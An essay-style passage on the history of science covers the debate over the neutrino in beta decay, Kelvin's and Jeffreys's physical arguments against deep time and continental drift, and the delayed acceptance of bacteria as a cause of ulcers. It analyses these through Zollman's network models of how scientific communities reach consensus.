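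### The missing energy in beta decay

In beta decay, a nucleus goes from one fixed energy to another. If it emits only an electron, conservation of energy requires all electrons from the same kind of nucleus to have practically the same energy. In 1914 James Chadwick found that their energies ranged continuously from almost zero to a maximum.

The law of conservation of energy did not seem to be in danger at first. Lise Meitner in Berlin argued that the electrons in beta decay left the nucleus with equal energies and then lost different amounts on their way out. Charles Ellis in Cambridge thought they started with different energies.

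In 1927 Ellis and William Wooster tested this by measuring the heat from radium E, now called bismuth-210, in a calorimeter thick enough to absorb the electrons and whatever they struck. *Construction and Analysis of a Many-Body Neutrino model* (2009) explains that if Meitner was right, the lost energy would still be in the calorimeter, and the heat per decay would match the maximum electron energy, a little over 1 million electronvolts (MeV). If Ellis was right, it would match the average, about 0.39 MeV. They measured 0.35 MeV, with an uncertainty of about 0.04 MeV.

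Meitner repeated the experiment with Wilhelm Orthmann and confirmed the result. According to *James Chadwick* (2020), they also ruled out a possibility that Ellis and Wooster had left open, that gamma rays were carrying energy out of the calorimeter undetected. So either energy was not conserved in beta decay, or something other than the electron was leaving the nucleus.

Niels Bohr chose the first answer, suggesting that energy might be conserved only on average over many decays. He had made a similar proposal in 1924, with Hendrik Kramers and John Slater, for light scattered by electrons, and experiments had contradicted it within a year. Bohr still had some reason to try the idea again. Physicists believed at the time that nuclei contained electrons, and the known laws could not explain how the electrons stayed there, so energy conservation might well fail inside the nucleus too.

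Wolfgang Pauli chose the second answer. In December 1930 he wrote to Meitner and other specialists in radioactivity that the nucleus might emit a light, neutral particle along with the electron, and that the two would share the available energy in varying proportions. He called this a desperate remedy and hesitated to publish it.

Pauli also hoped his particle would explain the spin of the nitrogen nucleus. Physicists thought this nucleus contained 14 protons and 7 electrons. An odd number of particles with spin ½ should have a half-integer total spin, but the measured spin was a whole number. Pauli wrongly supposed that his particle was another ingredient of the nucleus. Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, and 7 protons with 7 neutrons give the right spin. But Pauli's particle was now needed to explain how a neutron decays. A neutron, a proton and an electron each have spin ½, so a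 neutron cannot turn into just a proton and an electron without violating the conservation of angular momentum. A third particle of spin ½ balances both the energy and the spin.

### How Pauli's particle became testable

Although Pauli's particle looked like a textbook ad hoc change, with the missing energy and properties that would explain why nobody had noticed it, his proposal and Bohr's made different predictions about the electrons' energies, which physicists could already measure. If an unseen particle takes whatever energy the electron does not, no electron can ever have more than the full energy released, and the spectrum must stop sharply there. If energy is conserved only on average, the average electron should carry the full energy released, and many electrons should exceed it.

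In 1933 Ellis and Nevill Mott saw how to check whether to count the maximum or the average electron energy. The nucleus then called thorium C can turn into the same final form of lead by emitting an electron and then an alpha particle, or an alpha particle and then an electron. Both routes must release the same total energy. Modern values give 11.2 MeV for each route when the maximum electron energies are used and the gamma rays are included, but the totals differ when the average energies are used.

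This fitted Pauli's account and was awkward for Bohr's, but it did not show that the particle existed. At the Solvay conference in Brussels that October, Pauli presented his particle under the name "neutrino". *Neutrino, parity violaton, V-A* (2018) notes that he used this name to distinguish it from Chadwick's neutron.

Fermi's 1934 theory made the proposal much more definite. It gave the shape of the whole electron spectrum, and *Supernova Model Discrimination with Hyper-Kamiokande* (2020) explains that it related the shape near the upper end to the neutrino's mass. It also let physicists calculate how often a neutrino would react with matter, and the rate was discouragingly low. According to *The Physics of Neutrinos* (2013), stopping a 1 MeV neutrino would take about 50 light-years of water.

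Two years later, an experiment by Robert Shankland in Chicago seemed to support Bohr after all. Shankland scattered gamma rays off electrons. If energy and momentum are conserved in each collision, the scattered ray and the recoiling electron must leave at the same moment and at matching angles. He placed counters at those angles and found no more simultaneous signals than at other angles.

Dirac accepted the result almost at once. In *Nature* in February 1936 he proposed giving up exact conservation of energy, along with most of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons that he had helped to found. He dismissed the neutrino as an unobservable particle that its supporters had introduced to save the conservation law. Dirac later advised physicists to trust beautiful equations over discrepant data, but in 1936 he already disliked quantum electrodynamics, whose calculations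 kept producing infinite answers, and the experiment gave him a reason to drop it.

Within months, groups in Heidelberg and Copenhagen did similar experiments and found the simultaneous signals that Shankland had missed. Bohr publicly accepted that energy was conserved, including in beta decay, and Shankland later confirmed the new results with improved measurements. Anyone who had followed Dirac would have abandoned a correct law for less than a year. The error did little damage because other laboratories could repeat the work quickly and most physicists waited for the results.

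Detecting the neutrino required a source unknown in 1930, the nuclear reactor, which emits so many antineutrinos that a few will react in a tank of ordinary size. In 1956 Clyde Cowan, Frederick Reines and their colleagues set up tanks of water and cadmium chloride near a reactor in South Carolina. When an antineutrino strikes a proton, it produces a positron and a neutron. The positron meets an electron and immediately produces a flash of gamma rays. A few millionths of a second later, a cadmium nucleus captures the neutron and produces a second flash. The detectors recorded about three such pairs an hour, close to the predicted rate, and far fewer when the reactor was off.

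## Physics against geology: the age of the Earth and continental drift

Physicists could check Shankland's experiment by repeating it, but few geologists could follow the mathematics well enough to check a physicist's calculation that contradicted them. In 1862 William Thomson (1824–1907), the Glasgow physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, calculated an age for the Earth that left too little time for Charles Darwin's theory of evolution. In 1924 the Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces proposed for moving continents were far too weak. Both theories were right in their central idea, but most geologists rejected continental drift, while Darwin's supporters kept his theory.

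### Kelvin's cooling Earth

Rock gets hotter with depth, so heat must be escaping from the Earth's interior. Kelvin supposed that the Earth had once been molten, had solidified at the same high temperature throughout, and had then kept a cool surface. Soon after it solidified, the temperature would have risen very steeply just below the surface. The increase with depth would have become more gradual as the cold outer layer thickened, so Kelvin could use the present rate of increase to calculate how long the Earth had been cooling.

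In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), Kelvin used a solution that the French mathematician Joseph Fourier had found for heat flow in a solid. At the surface it gives

G = V/√(πκt), and therefore t = V²/(πκG²),

where G is the rise in temperature per foot of depth, V the original temperature above that of the surface, κ a measure of how readily heat spreads through rock, and t the time. Kelvin took V as 7,000°F, a common estimate for melting rock. He took κ as 400 square feet per year, from underground temperatures measured near Edinburgh. For G he used 1°F per 50 feet, a rough average of reports that ranged from 1/110 to 1/15 of a degree per foot. The result is about 98 million years. Because these figures were uncertain, he gave a range of 20 to 400 million.

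Because V and G are squared, modest errors in them greatly change the calculated age. In 1878 the English geologist T. Mellard Reade pointed out that small changes in the assumptions could give anything from 25 million to 1.6 billion years (Burchfield 1975, *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*).

Better data later shortened Kelvin's estimate. The American physicist Carl Barus found that a typical basaltic rock was fully liquid at 1,200°C, whereas Kelvin had assumed almost 3,900°C. The lower temperature alone would have cut Kelvin's estimate from 100 million years to a little under 10 million. But pressure raises the melting point at depth, and when the American geologist Clarence King allowed for this, he got 24 million. Kelvin, in *The Age of the Earth as an Abode Fitted for Life* (1897), settled on 20 to 40 million years, probably much nearer 20.

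A separate calculation about the Sun gave Kelvin confidence in his estimate of the Earth's age. The only plausible source he knew for the Sun's heat was the gravitational energy released as its matter fell together, and he thought this energy had probably kept the Sun shining for less than 100 million years.

### How Darwin and the geologists responded

British geologists of the 1860s mostly followed Charles Lyell, who explained the Earth's features by slow, familiar processes acting over practically unlimited time. Darwin relied on Lyell's long timescale because natural selection builds new species slowly, from small variations. In the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he estimated that erosion of the Weald, a valley in southern England, had taken about 300 million years. Critics attacked the estimate at once, and he removed it from the third edition in 1861.

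Darwin could not get rid of Kelvin's limit so easily. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin, Kelvin's business partner, used it against natural selection in a review of 1867, and two years later Darwin called Kelvin's views "one of my sorest troubles". In the last edition of the *Origin* he granted that conditions, and therefore species, might have changed faster when the Earth was young. But he added that nobody knew how fast species change, and that many scientists doubted, correctly as it turned out, whether anyone knew enough about the Earth's interior to calculate its age.

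Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, instead made evolution fit Kelvin's limit. He adopted a theory that ice ages occur when the Earth's orbit is more elongated. The orbit had been unusually round for 60,000 years, so he argued that the climate had been unusually stable and that species were now changing more slowly than normal. By this reasoning, the Cambrian period, which has the earliest abundant animal fossils, began only 24 million years ago, whereas the modern figure is about 540 million.

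Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, argued in 1869 that biologists had no independent measure of time and would simply have to assume faster evolution if geologists shortened their timescale. He also compared mathematics to a mill that grinds whatever one puts into it, and said that pages of formulae could not get "a definite result out of loose data". Burchfield considers this Huxley's strongest point, but Kelvin's opponents made little use of it for decades.

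Many geologists accepted Kelvin's estimate of 100 million years. Calculations from the thickness of sedimentary rocks seemed to confirm it, but Burchfield finds that Kelvin's result had influenced virtually all of them, directly or indirectly, so they were not an independent check.

When physicists argued for still shorter ages, geologists resisted. In 1892 Archibald Geikie, who had been among the first to accept an age of 100 million years, said that there must be a flaw in the physical argument, though he could not say where. He had good grounds, since the rocks were direct evidence, while Kelvin's model of the Earth's interior rested on assumptions. Einstein later took much the same position on Kaufmann's electron experiments.

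### Perry finds the fault

In 1894 Lord Salisbury, a former prime minister, used Kelvin's limit against natural selection in a speech to the British Association. The speech provoked John Perry, an engineer and Kelvin's former assistant, to examine the assumptions behind the limit. Kelvin had treated the Earth as a rigid body that conducts heat equally well throughout. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) explains Perry's alternative, in which a thin solid lid covers an interior that is at least partly fluid. The fluid circulates and carries heat up to the lid, a process called convection. Heat then reaches the surface from the whole interior rather than from only the outer hundred kilometres or so, and the temperature gradient stays steep for much longer.

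A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Under a lid 50 km thick, Kelvin's gradient of about 36°C per kilometre implies that the interior is now about 1,800°C hotter than the surface. It started about 3,900°C hotter. Since heat escapes through the lid in proportion to this difference, the time needed is

t = (LR/3κ) × ln(3,900/1,800),

where L is the thickness of the lid and R the Earth's radius. With Kelvin's value for κ, this comes to about 2.2 billion years. Perry likewise found the measured gradient consistent with any age up to 2 or 3 billion.

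In *Nature* in January 1895, Perry argued that Kelvin could not set a maximum age for the Earth while other states of its interior were possible, though he did not claim to know its actual state. Kelvin had already conceded to him privately that underground heat alone might allow 4 billion years, but insisted that the Sun still limited the Earth's age to a few score million. In his published reply, which appears in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin cited new measurements showing that hot rock does not conduct heat better than cold rock. These answered one version of Perry's argument, in which conductivity rises with temperature, but did not address convection.

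Kelvin rejected a fluid interior because the tides showed that the Earth was as rigid as steel to a great depth. Perry replied that rock might be rigid for hours and still flow over a thousand million years. He alluded to cobbler's wax, which Kelvin himself liked to use in a demonstration. Bullets placed on the wax seem to rest there, but sink through it within a year.

### Radioactivity and the Sun

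In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde announced that radium constantly gives off heat. Rutherford, with Kelvin in the audience, said the discovery removed the limit on the Earth's age, and many people still think Kelvin's mistake was not knowing about radioactivity. Perry's point matters far more to the cooling calculation. In a rigid Earth, only heat from the outer 100 km could have reached the surface in 100 million years. That layer is about 5 per cent of the volume of the mantle, the rock between the crust and the core, so adding its radioactive heat would hardly have changed Kelvin's answer. Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists*, makes the same diagnosis and adds that the Earth would very likely convect even without radioactive heat.

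Kelvin did, however, miss a source of the Sun's energy. Stacey (2000), in *Kelvin's age of the Earth paradox revisited*, argues that the Sun was always the stronger constraint on the Earth's age, since few people would have trusted the cooling calculation without it. Radioactivity could not supply the Sun's heat either, and its source remained a puzzle until physicists recognized nuclear fusion in the 1930s.

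Radioactivity overturned Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age by providing a way to date rocks. Uranium decays into lead at a steady rate, so a mineral's age can be calculated from the proportion of lead in it. In 1907 Boltwood used this method to obtain ages of up to about 2 billion years. Geologists could then accept a long timescale without knowing exactly why Kelvin had been wrong, and most forgot Perry's argument that solid rock can flow.

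### Wegener's moving continents

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single land mass and had since drifted apart. Oreskes recounts in *Continental Drift* that mapmakers had noticed since the seventeenth century that the Atlantic coasts fit together. Wegener added that rock formations matched across the ocean. The remains of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have crossed an ocean, occur in both Brazil and southern Africa. Ice sheets left traces about 300 million years ago in South America, Africa, India and Australia, and some of those traces are now in the tropics. A single ice cap could explain them all if those lands had once lain together near the South Pole.

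Geologists already explained the fossils by former land connections between continents. O'Hara (2018), in *Continental Drift*, notes that geologists working in Africa and India had inferred such connections by the 1870s, and that most assumed the connecting land had sunk to form ocean floor. By Wegener's time this assumption conflicted with isostasy, the finding that continents consist of lighter rock floating on denser rock. A continent could no more sink than an iceberg could. Drift explained the connections without requiring any land to sink.

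Some of Wegener's evidence was bad. He relied on longitude measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe by ten metres a year or more. The true rate is about two centimetres, far too small for the instruments of his day to detect.

### Jeffreys's calculation and Holmes's reply

Wegener suggested two forces that might move continents. The Earth's rotation pushes a floating continent slightly towards the equator, and the pull of the Sun and Moon drags it slightly westwards. In *The Earth* (1924), Jeffreys showed that both were far too weak to overcome the strength of rock and raise mountains.

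The push towards the equator, the stronger of the two, is at most about two millionths of a continent's weight. A force equal to a fraction f of the weight of a slab of width L can hold up a ridge roughly f × L high at the slab's leading edge. For a continent 5,000 km wide, the ridge would be about 10 metres high, far lower than the Alps and the Himalayas, which Wegener hoped to explain with these forces.

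The calculation refuted Wegener's mechanism but not drift itself, since some other force might have been moving the continents. This is another instance of Duhem's problem. Wegener regarded the cause as unsolved and wrote that the Newton of drift theory had not yet appeared.

Arthur Holmes, an English geologist and a pioneer of radioactive dating, soon proposed a better mechanism for drift. In a 1927 lecture, published in 1931, he suggested that radioactive heat drives slow convection in the mantle. Rising currents would split a continent and carry the pieces apart, new ocean floor would form between them, and old material would sink elsewhere. The continents would not have to plough through the sea floor, because the mantle would carry them. Jeffreys did not think this impossible, but he thought it would work only by a fluke. Holmes was cautious too, and warned in his 1944 textbook that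 a mechanism invented to meet a theory's requirements had no scientific value until independent evidence supported it.

### Why American geologists objected

In November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on continental drift in New York. Its Dutch organizer, W. A. J. M. van Waterschoot van der Gracht, favoured the theory, but several prominent American contributors attacked it. Historians have often treated the meeting as the moment when Americans turned against Wegener. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this because Americans had already discussed drift extensively. It also argues that the symposium papers were too weak to justify rejecting every theory of moving continents.

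Many of the objections were about method. In INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*, a collection of contemporary reactions, one critic complains that Wegener began with an idea and searched the literature selectively for support. The American seismologist Harry Fielding Reid wrote that science progresses by patiently comparing observations and inferring their cause, not by guessing a cause and deducing its effects. Popper later recommended almost exactly the method Reid condemned, provided that scientists then tried hard to refute the guess.

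Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, made these standards central to her explanation of why Americans were so hostile to drift when many Europeans were receptive. She rejects the usual account, that drift failed for lack of a mechanism. Geologists had accepted the ice ages long before they agreed on what caused them. Geologists were also dissatisfied with their existing theories. In 1921 the Harvard geologist Reginald Daly complained of "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building" (quoted in Oreskes, 2011, *Plate tectonics*).

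Drift also cast doubt on a method that American surveyors relied on. They corrected their gravity measurements using John Henry Pratt's version of isostasy, in which the crust reaches the same depth everywhere and mountains stand high because their rock is less dense. This made the calculations simple and gave good results. But if drifting continents crumple at the edges, the crust under mountains should be thicker, as in George Airy's rival version. Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* reports Oreskes's view that commitment to Pratt's model made many Americans reluctant to accept drift.

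Method and practice do not fully explain why drift was received differently on different continents. The English geologist Philip Lake shared the American complaint about method, writing of Wegener in 1922 that "he is not seeking the truth; he is advocating a cause". NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* offers a simpler reason for the difference: few North American geologists worked in the Southern Hemisphere, where much of the best evidence lay.

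### Magnetic rocks and the sea floor

New evidence came from magnetism in the 1950s. When lava cools, its iron minerals record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. If the field resembles that of a bar magnet along the Earth's axis, its angle to the horizontal, I, depends on the latitude λ:

tan I = 2 tan λ.

Lava that solidified 30° from the equator therefore preserves an angle of 49°, wherever it lies today. British physicists used such measurements to trace the apparent position of the magnetic pole through time. Rocks from Europe and North America gave different paths, but these roughly coincided if the Atlantic was closed. Rocks from India indicated that India had once been south of the equator. Sceptics could still reply that the rocks' magnetism had changed since they formed, or that the ancient field had more than two poles.

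The evidence from the sea floor was harder to explain away. The American geologist Harry Hess proposed around 1960 that new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards on both sides. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews in Cambridge saw how to test this. Spreading floor should record reversals of the Earth's magnetic field as stripes of alternating magnetism, parallel to the ridge and symmetrical about it. The widths of the stripes should also match the intervals between reversals, which geologists were working out from lava on land.

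In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published a survey across a ridge in the South Pacific, and its results closely matched both predictions. The sea floor there was spreading at about 4.5 cm a year on each side. At that rate, rock formed during the most recent reversal, then dated to about 700,000 years ago, would be some 30 km from the ridge. The next year Lynn Sykes used earthquakes to confirm another prediction, about which way the sea floor slips along the faults that connect sections of ridge. Within a few years most geologists accepted that continents move, as part of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates that carry both continents and sea floor.

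### Did a false refutation delay drift?

Before 1950, geologists had good reason to pursue drift but not enough to accept it. Its supporters could explain fossils, rocks and ancient climates together, and Holmes later gave them a possible mechanism. In 2012 the philosophers Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber argued that dismissing drift as unworthy of pursuit was therefore irrational. Accepting drift is harder to defend, because the measurements from Greenland were unreliable, nobody had evidence that Holmes's currents existed, and opponents could still explain the fossils by narrow land bridges, which raised fewer problems than sunken continents.

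Some geologists pursued continental drift. In 1923 the South African Alexander du Toit went to South America, with money from the Carnegie Institution of Washington, to compare its rocks with those at home. He found many more similarities, but drift still had few supporters. *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties*, by Fano and Macchia, describes it as still barely a working hypothesis little more than half a century ago.

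Strict falsification explains only part of the resistance to continental drift. Jeffreys's calculation led some people to mistakenly reject drift along with Wegener's forces. Holmes had answered that objection by 1931, but most geologists still did not take up the theory. The more important causes were a standard of method that discouraged bold hypotheses, practices that depended on fixed continents, and a lack of decisive tests.

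American Scientist's suggestion that geologists might have accepted drift decades earlier if they had understood Perry seems too optimistic. Perry's argument would have weakened the case for a rigid Earth, but Holmes used convection in the same way and persuaded few people. The decisive evidence also depended on later instruments and surveys. Physics Today's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change* notes that some of these came from Cold War naval research on the environment in which submarines operate. More support between the wars could have produced more work like du Toit's, and perhaps an earlier start on the magnetism of rocks on land, but it could hardly have produced the magnetic surveys of the sea floor before the 1950s.

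## Stomach bacteria and models of premature agreement

Geologists needed sea-floor surveys from the 1950s and 1960s to settle the argument over continental drift. Doctors needed much less to test whether bacteria cause peptic ulcers, open sores in the lining of the stomach or duodenum (the first part of the intestine). By 1950 they had a stain that makes the bacteria visible and antibiotics that can kill them, yet most did not accept the bacterial theory until the 1990s. Many writers blame one mistaken study, which the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published in 1954. The philosopher Kevin Zollman concluded from the case that scientists can share their results too widely.

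### Palmer's missing bacteria

In 1893 the Italian anatomist Giulio Bizzozero described spiral organisms in the stomachs of dogs. J. L. Doenges reported similar ones in 1938, in all 43 of the monkeys he examined and in 43 per cent of 242 human stomachs at autopsy. Two years later Stone Freedberg and L. E. Barron found them in 37 per cent of 35 stomachs on which surgeons had operated, but saw no evidence that the organisms caused disease. When they presented the work, some doctors in the audience recalled ulcers that had cleared up while patients were taking bismuth and other metals for syphilis.

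Palmer looked for the organisms in living patients, using a suction tube to remove small pieces of stomach lining. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) gives his sample as 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy. He found no spiral bacteria and concluded that earlier observers had seen bacteria from the mouth, which multiplied in the stomach only after death or close to an ulcer.

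This conclusion depended on the auxiliary assumption that Palmer's method would have shown the bacteria if they had been there. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, note that he used haematoxylin and eosin, a stain that shows tissue structure very well but these bacteria poorly. Palmer cited a paper in which Freedberg and Barron had recommended a silver stain, which pathologists routinely used to find the spiral bacteria of syphilis.

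The stain may not fully explain why Palmer missed the bacteria. In a later comparison of 96 specimens, silver or Gram's stain, another common method, revealed spiral bacteria in 56, and Gram's stain alone would have detected 33 of those. Even a poor stain should have revealed some bacteria in the more than a thousand people Palmer examined. The bacteria live mainly in the antrum, the lower part of the stomach, and Palmer could not see where his tube was taking tissue, so he may often have sampled the wrong part.

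### Why doctors trusted the acid theory

Most doctors thought that ulcers formed when stomach acid overwhelmed the lining's defences. Karl Schwarz had declared in 1910, "No acid, no ulcer". The American surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could produce ulcers, and in 1943 he introduced an operation that cut the vagus nerve, which stimulates acid secretion. The operation worked well enough to remain a standard treatment until the late 1970s. According to Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, by the time the bacterial theory was revived, treatments that neutralized or suppressed acid healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, against about 30 per cent for a placebo.

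This was good evidence that acid helps to cause ulcers, but it did not show why some people's stomachs could not withstand it. Ulcers also tended to return when patients stopped the treatment. Doctors attributed this to an underlying tendency to form ulcers, which drugs did not affect. That explanation accounted for the anomaly but offered little that could be tested.

A few people went on finding signs of bacteria. John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, but no journal would publish his results and the authorities fined him. In 1975 the English researchers Howard Steer and Duncan Colin-Jones saw bacteria in 80 per cent of their patients with gastric ulcers. They tried to culture the bacteria but grew only *Pseudomonas*, which was probably a contaminant.

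### Warren and Marshall

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed curved bacteria on a patient's inflamed stomach lining. It was then a "known fact" that bacteria could not grow there, Warren recalls in *Reminiscences on Helicobacter pylori*. His colleagues challenged him to find more cases, and he soon found the bacteria in about a third of his stomach biopsies.

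Barry Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined him in 1981. They tried to grow the bacteria in air with little oxygen, a method that microbiologists had developed for the related genus *Campylobacter*. The first 34 attempts failed, probably because the laboratory discarded the plates after two days. Over the Easter holiday of 1982, a plate stayed in the incubator several days longer, and colonies appeared. Biologists now call the species *Helicobacter pylori*.

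*Unidentified Curved Bacilli on Gastric Epithelium in Active Chronic Gastritis* (Warren and Marshall, 1983), a pair of letters to *The Lancet*, described the bacteria and raised the possibility that they contributed to ulcers. The full results, from 100 patients, followed in 1984. Warren graded the inflammation and the bacteria separately, and a statistician combined the data only at the end. The bacteria were present in 38 of 40 patients with active inflammation and in only 2 of 31 with none. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had them. The association with inflammation remained after Marshall and Warren excluded everyone with an ulcer, which counted against the old idea that the bacteria merely settled in damaged tissue.

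Other groups confirmed the association within about a year, but it could not show which caused which. Gleed recounts in *Acute gastritis and the Nobel prize* that Marshall drank beef broth containing about a billion of the bacteria in July 1984. He developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, but not an ulcer. This supported only the first step of the theory, that the bacteria cause gastritis, and in only one person.

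The more important test was whether ulcers stayed away once the bacteria had gone. Double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors knew who got which treatment, gave limited results at first, because bismuth with a single antibiotic eliminated the bacteria in only about a quarter of patients. Better combinations raised this to 80 per cent. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard 1997) gives a cure rate of 90 per cent for duodenal ulcers after eradication. The rate was lower for gastric ulcers, about a third of which come from aspirin and similar drugs.

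Many gastroenterologists initially thought the theory preposterous. An Australian conference in 1983 accepted 59 of 67 submissions but rejected Marshall's. A US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for ulcers in 1994, and Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005. The treatment trials took most of the ten years between their paper and the panel, which makes the delay look less like stubbornness.

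### How a group can settle on the worse option

In his 2010 model, Zollman compared research to playing two slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. A gambler learns about a machine only by playing it. Doctors who prescribe only antacids likewise learn nothing about antibiotics.

1. Each agent starts with a random opinion of how often each of two methods succeeds.
2. In every round, each agent tries whichever method currently looks better 1,000 times and counts the successes.
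3. The agents revise their opinions by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, using their own results and those of their neighbours in a network.
4. The group succeeds if every agent is using the better method after 10,000 rounds.

Two numbers, α and β, represent an agent's opinion of a method. They work like remembered successes and failures, so the agent expects a success rate of α/(α + β). After s successes in n new trials, the expected rate becomes

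(α + s)/(α + β + n).

Zollman made the methods almost equally good, with success rates of 0.500 and 0.499, and drew the starting values of α and β from the range 0 to 4. Agents in a ring, who saw only their two neighbours' results, agreed on the better method more often than agents who saw everyone's. He then tried every possible network of up to six agents and found that those with more links did worse on average.

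Suppose, for example, that six doctors sit in a ring and all know that antacids help half of their patients. Antibiotics help 60 per cent, but nobody knows this. Doctors 1 and 4, on opposite sides of the ring, start with α = 3 and β = 2 for antibiotics, so they expect a success rate of 0.6 and prescribe antibiotics. The other four start with α = 2 and β = 3, so they expect 0.4 and prescribe antacids. Each doctor treats ten patients. Doctor 4 has the expected six successes with antibiotics, but Doctor 1 is unlucky and has only three.

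If all six see both results, each knows of nine successes in twenty trials. Doctors 1 and 4 now expect antibiotics to work at a rate of (3 + 9)/25 = 0.48, and the others expect (2 + 9)/25 = 0.44. Both rates are below 0.5, so everyone prescribes antacids. They learn nothing about antibiotics from further results with antacids, so they never change their minds.

If the doctors see only their neighbours' results, Doctor 1 still gives up, but Doctor 4 expects (3 + 6)/15 = 0.60 and continues. Doctor 4's two neighbours now expect (2 + 6)/15 = 0.53 and switch to antibiotics, so three doctors are testing the better treatment instead of two.

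The table gives the chances of the two extreme outcomes after one round, over all the results that Doctors 1 and 4 might get.

| After one round | All results shared | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody prescribes antibiotics | 13% | 3% |
| Everybody prescribes antibiotics | 76% | 40% |

The ring is much less likely to lose the better treatment, but it also takes longer to adopt it.

### Stubbornness and rewards

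Stubborn agents can also protect a good option. Suppose Doctor 4 in the example had the same initial estimate but ten times as much remembered experience, so that α = 30 and β = 20. After seeing all twenty results, Doctor 4 would expect (30 + 9)/70 = 0.56 and keep prescribing antibiotics.

Zollman tested this by raising the upper limit on the starting values of α and β. At a limit of about 3,000, the shape of the network hardly mattered. When the limit was several thousand higher, the order reversed and the groups whose members shared all their results did best. They did not give up a method too early, and they eventually had enough evidence to agree. Stubborn agents in a ring often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as a failure. He concluded that groups benefit from "transient diversity", disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends.

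Popper said that science needs some dogmatism but did not say how much. In Zollman's model, the right amount depends on how freely the other scientists communicate.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher had suggested another way to keep a group divided. In work beginning in 1990, he argued that scientists who want credit may spread themselves over several methods even if they all agree on which is most promising. Suppose that one method has a 60 per cent chance of success if ten scientists work on it and 58 per cent if eight do, while a second has a 20 per cent chance with the other two. If the chances are independent, dividing the group raises the chance of at least one success from 60 to about 66 per cent. If those who succeed share the credit equally, each of the eight can expect 0.58/8, or about 0.07, of a prize and each of the two 0.20/2, or 0.10. Scientists who want credit therefore have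 a reason to choose the neglected method. But this works only if journals and funders will reward success with an unpopular method, and Lykoudis was fined rather than rewarded.

### How far the model applies

*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran models of this kind with different settings and found that the advantage of sparse communication often disappeared. It appears mainly when the problem is hard, with few agents, little data and methods of nearly equal merit. The example of the six doctors shows why. If each treats 100 patients instead of ten, the chance that the group sharing everything abandons antibiotics after one round falls from 13 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent. The ring then offers almost no extra protection and is still slower. Rosenstock and colleagues call reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation" for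 real scientists.

Later work has looked for other ways to preserve diversity and examined their drawbacks. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, compare several mechanisms and warn that these can delay agreement on a good theory. They favour measures such as having funding bodies coordinate research topics, which would keep several lines of research active without hiding anyone's results. In the simulations of *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), agents who gave less weight to their neighbours' evidence took longer to reach the truth.

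The question is still open. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026) is about how better information can make a group's search worse when a rule allows only one answer, and *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026) discusses whether such models need agents who can entertain rival theories.

### Was Palmer to blame?

Zollman's account of the ulcer case holds only if doctors were actively investigating bacteria until Palmer's result spread. Radomski and colleagues checked this by searching the medical database PubMed for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 contained the word "acid" or a related one. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed the idea in any detail. Marshall and Warren's own 1984 paper is closer to this finding than the later legend is, since they wrote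 that a bacterial cause had "not really been considered" until then.

Researchers had proposed bacterial causes for ulcers much earlier. In the 1900s Fenton Turck blamed a common gut bacterium, and from 1915 Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, but other researchers could not reproduce their results. These failures counted only against those particular bacteria, much as Jeffreys's calculation had counted against Wegener's forces but not against drift. Meanwhile, the success of Dragstedt's operation drew attention to acid, and a rise in ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War drew attention to stress.

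The survey covers only one decade and one language, and it lacks data on how often other researchers cited Palmer. He may have discouraged some people from reviving the theory, but he could not have ended the debate, because there had hardly been one for ten years.

Šešelja and Straßer's conclusion about communication is almost the opposite of Zollman's. They argue that the bacterial theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, partly by the standards of Lakatos's research programmes, and that information had not spread well enough. The facts about the stain support them, since the warning was already in print. Pathologists who saw the bacteria and clinicians who treated ulcers also seldom read each other's work.

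Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example, because a widely read misleading result also has many potential critics. The helium-6 experiment on beta decay comes closer to Zollman's model than Palmer's study does, since specialists accepted its wrong answer for about four years. But physicists kept doing other relevant experiments, whereas Zollman's agents stop collecting evidence about the method they reject.

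The ulcer case is therefore weak on the second test for premature abandonment, that the theory was abandoned because of the contrary result, but stronger on the third. Someone who took the theory seriously in 1955 could have repeated Palmer's study with a silver stain and would probably have found the bacteria within months. Curing ulcers would have been harder. Early trials in the 1980s often failed to eliminate the bacteria even though the investigators knew which bacteria to target, so a small antibiotic trial in 1955 might have produced another misleading negative result.

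## Lakatos's research programmes

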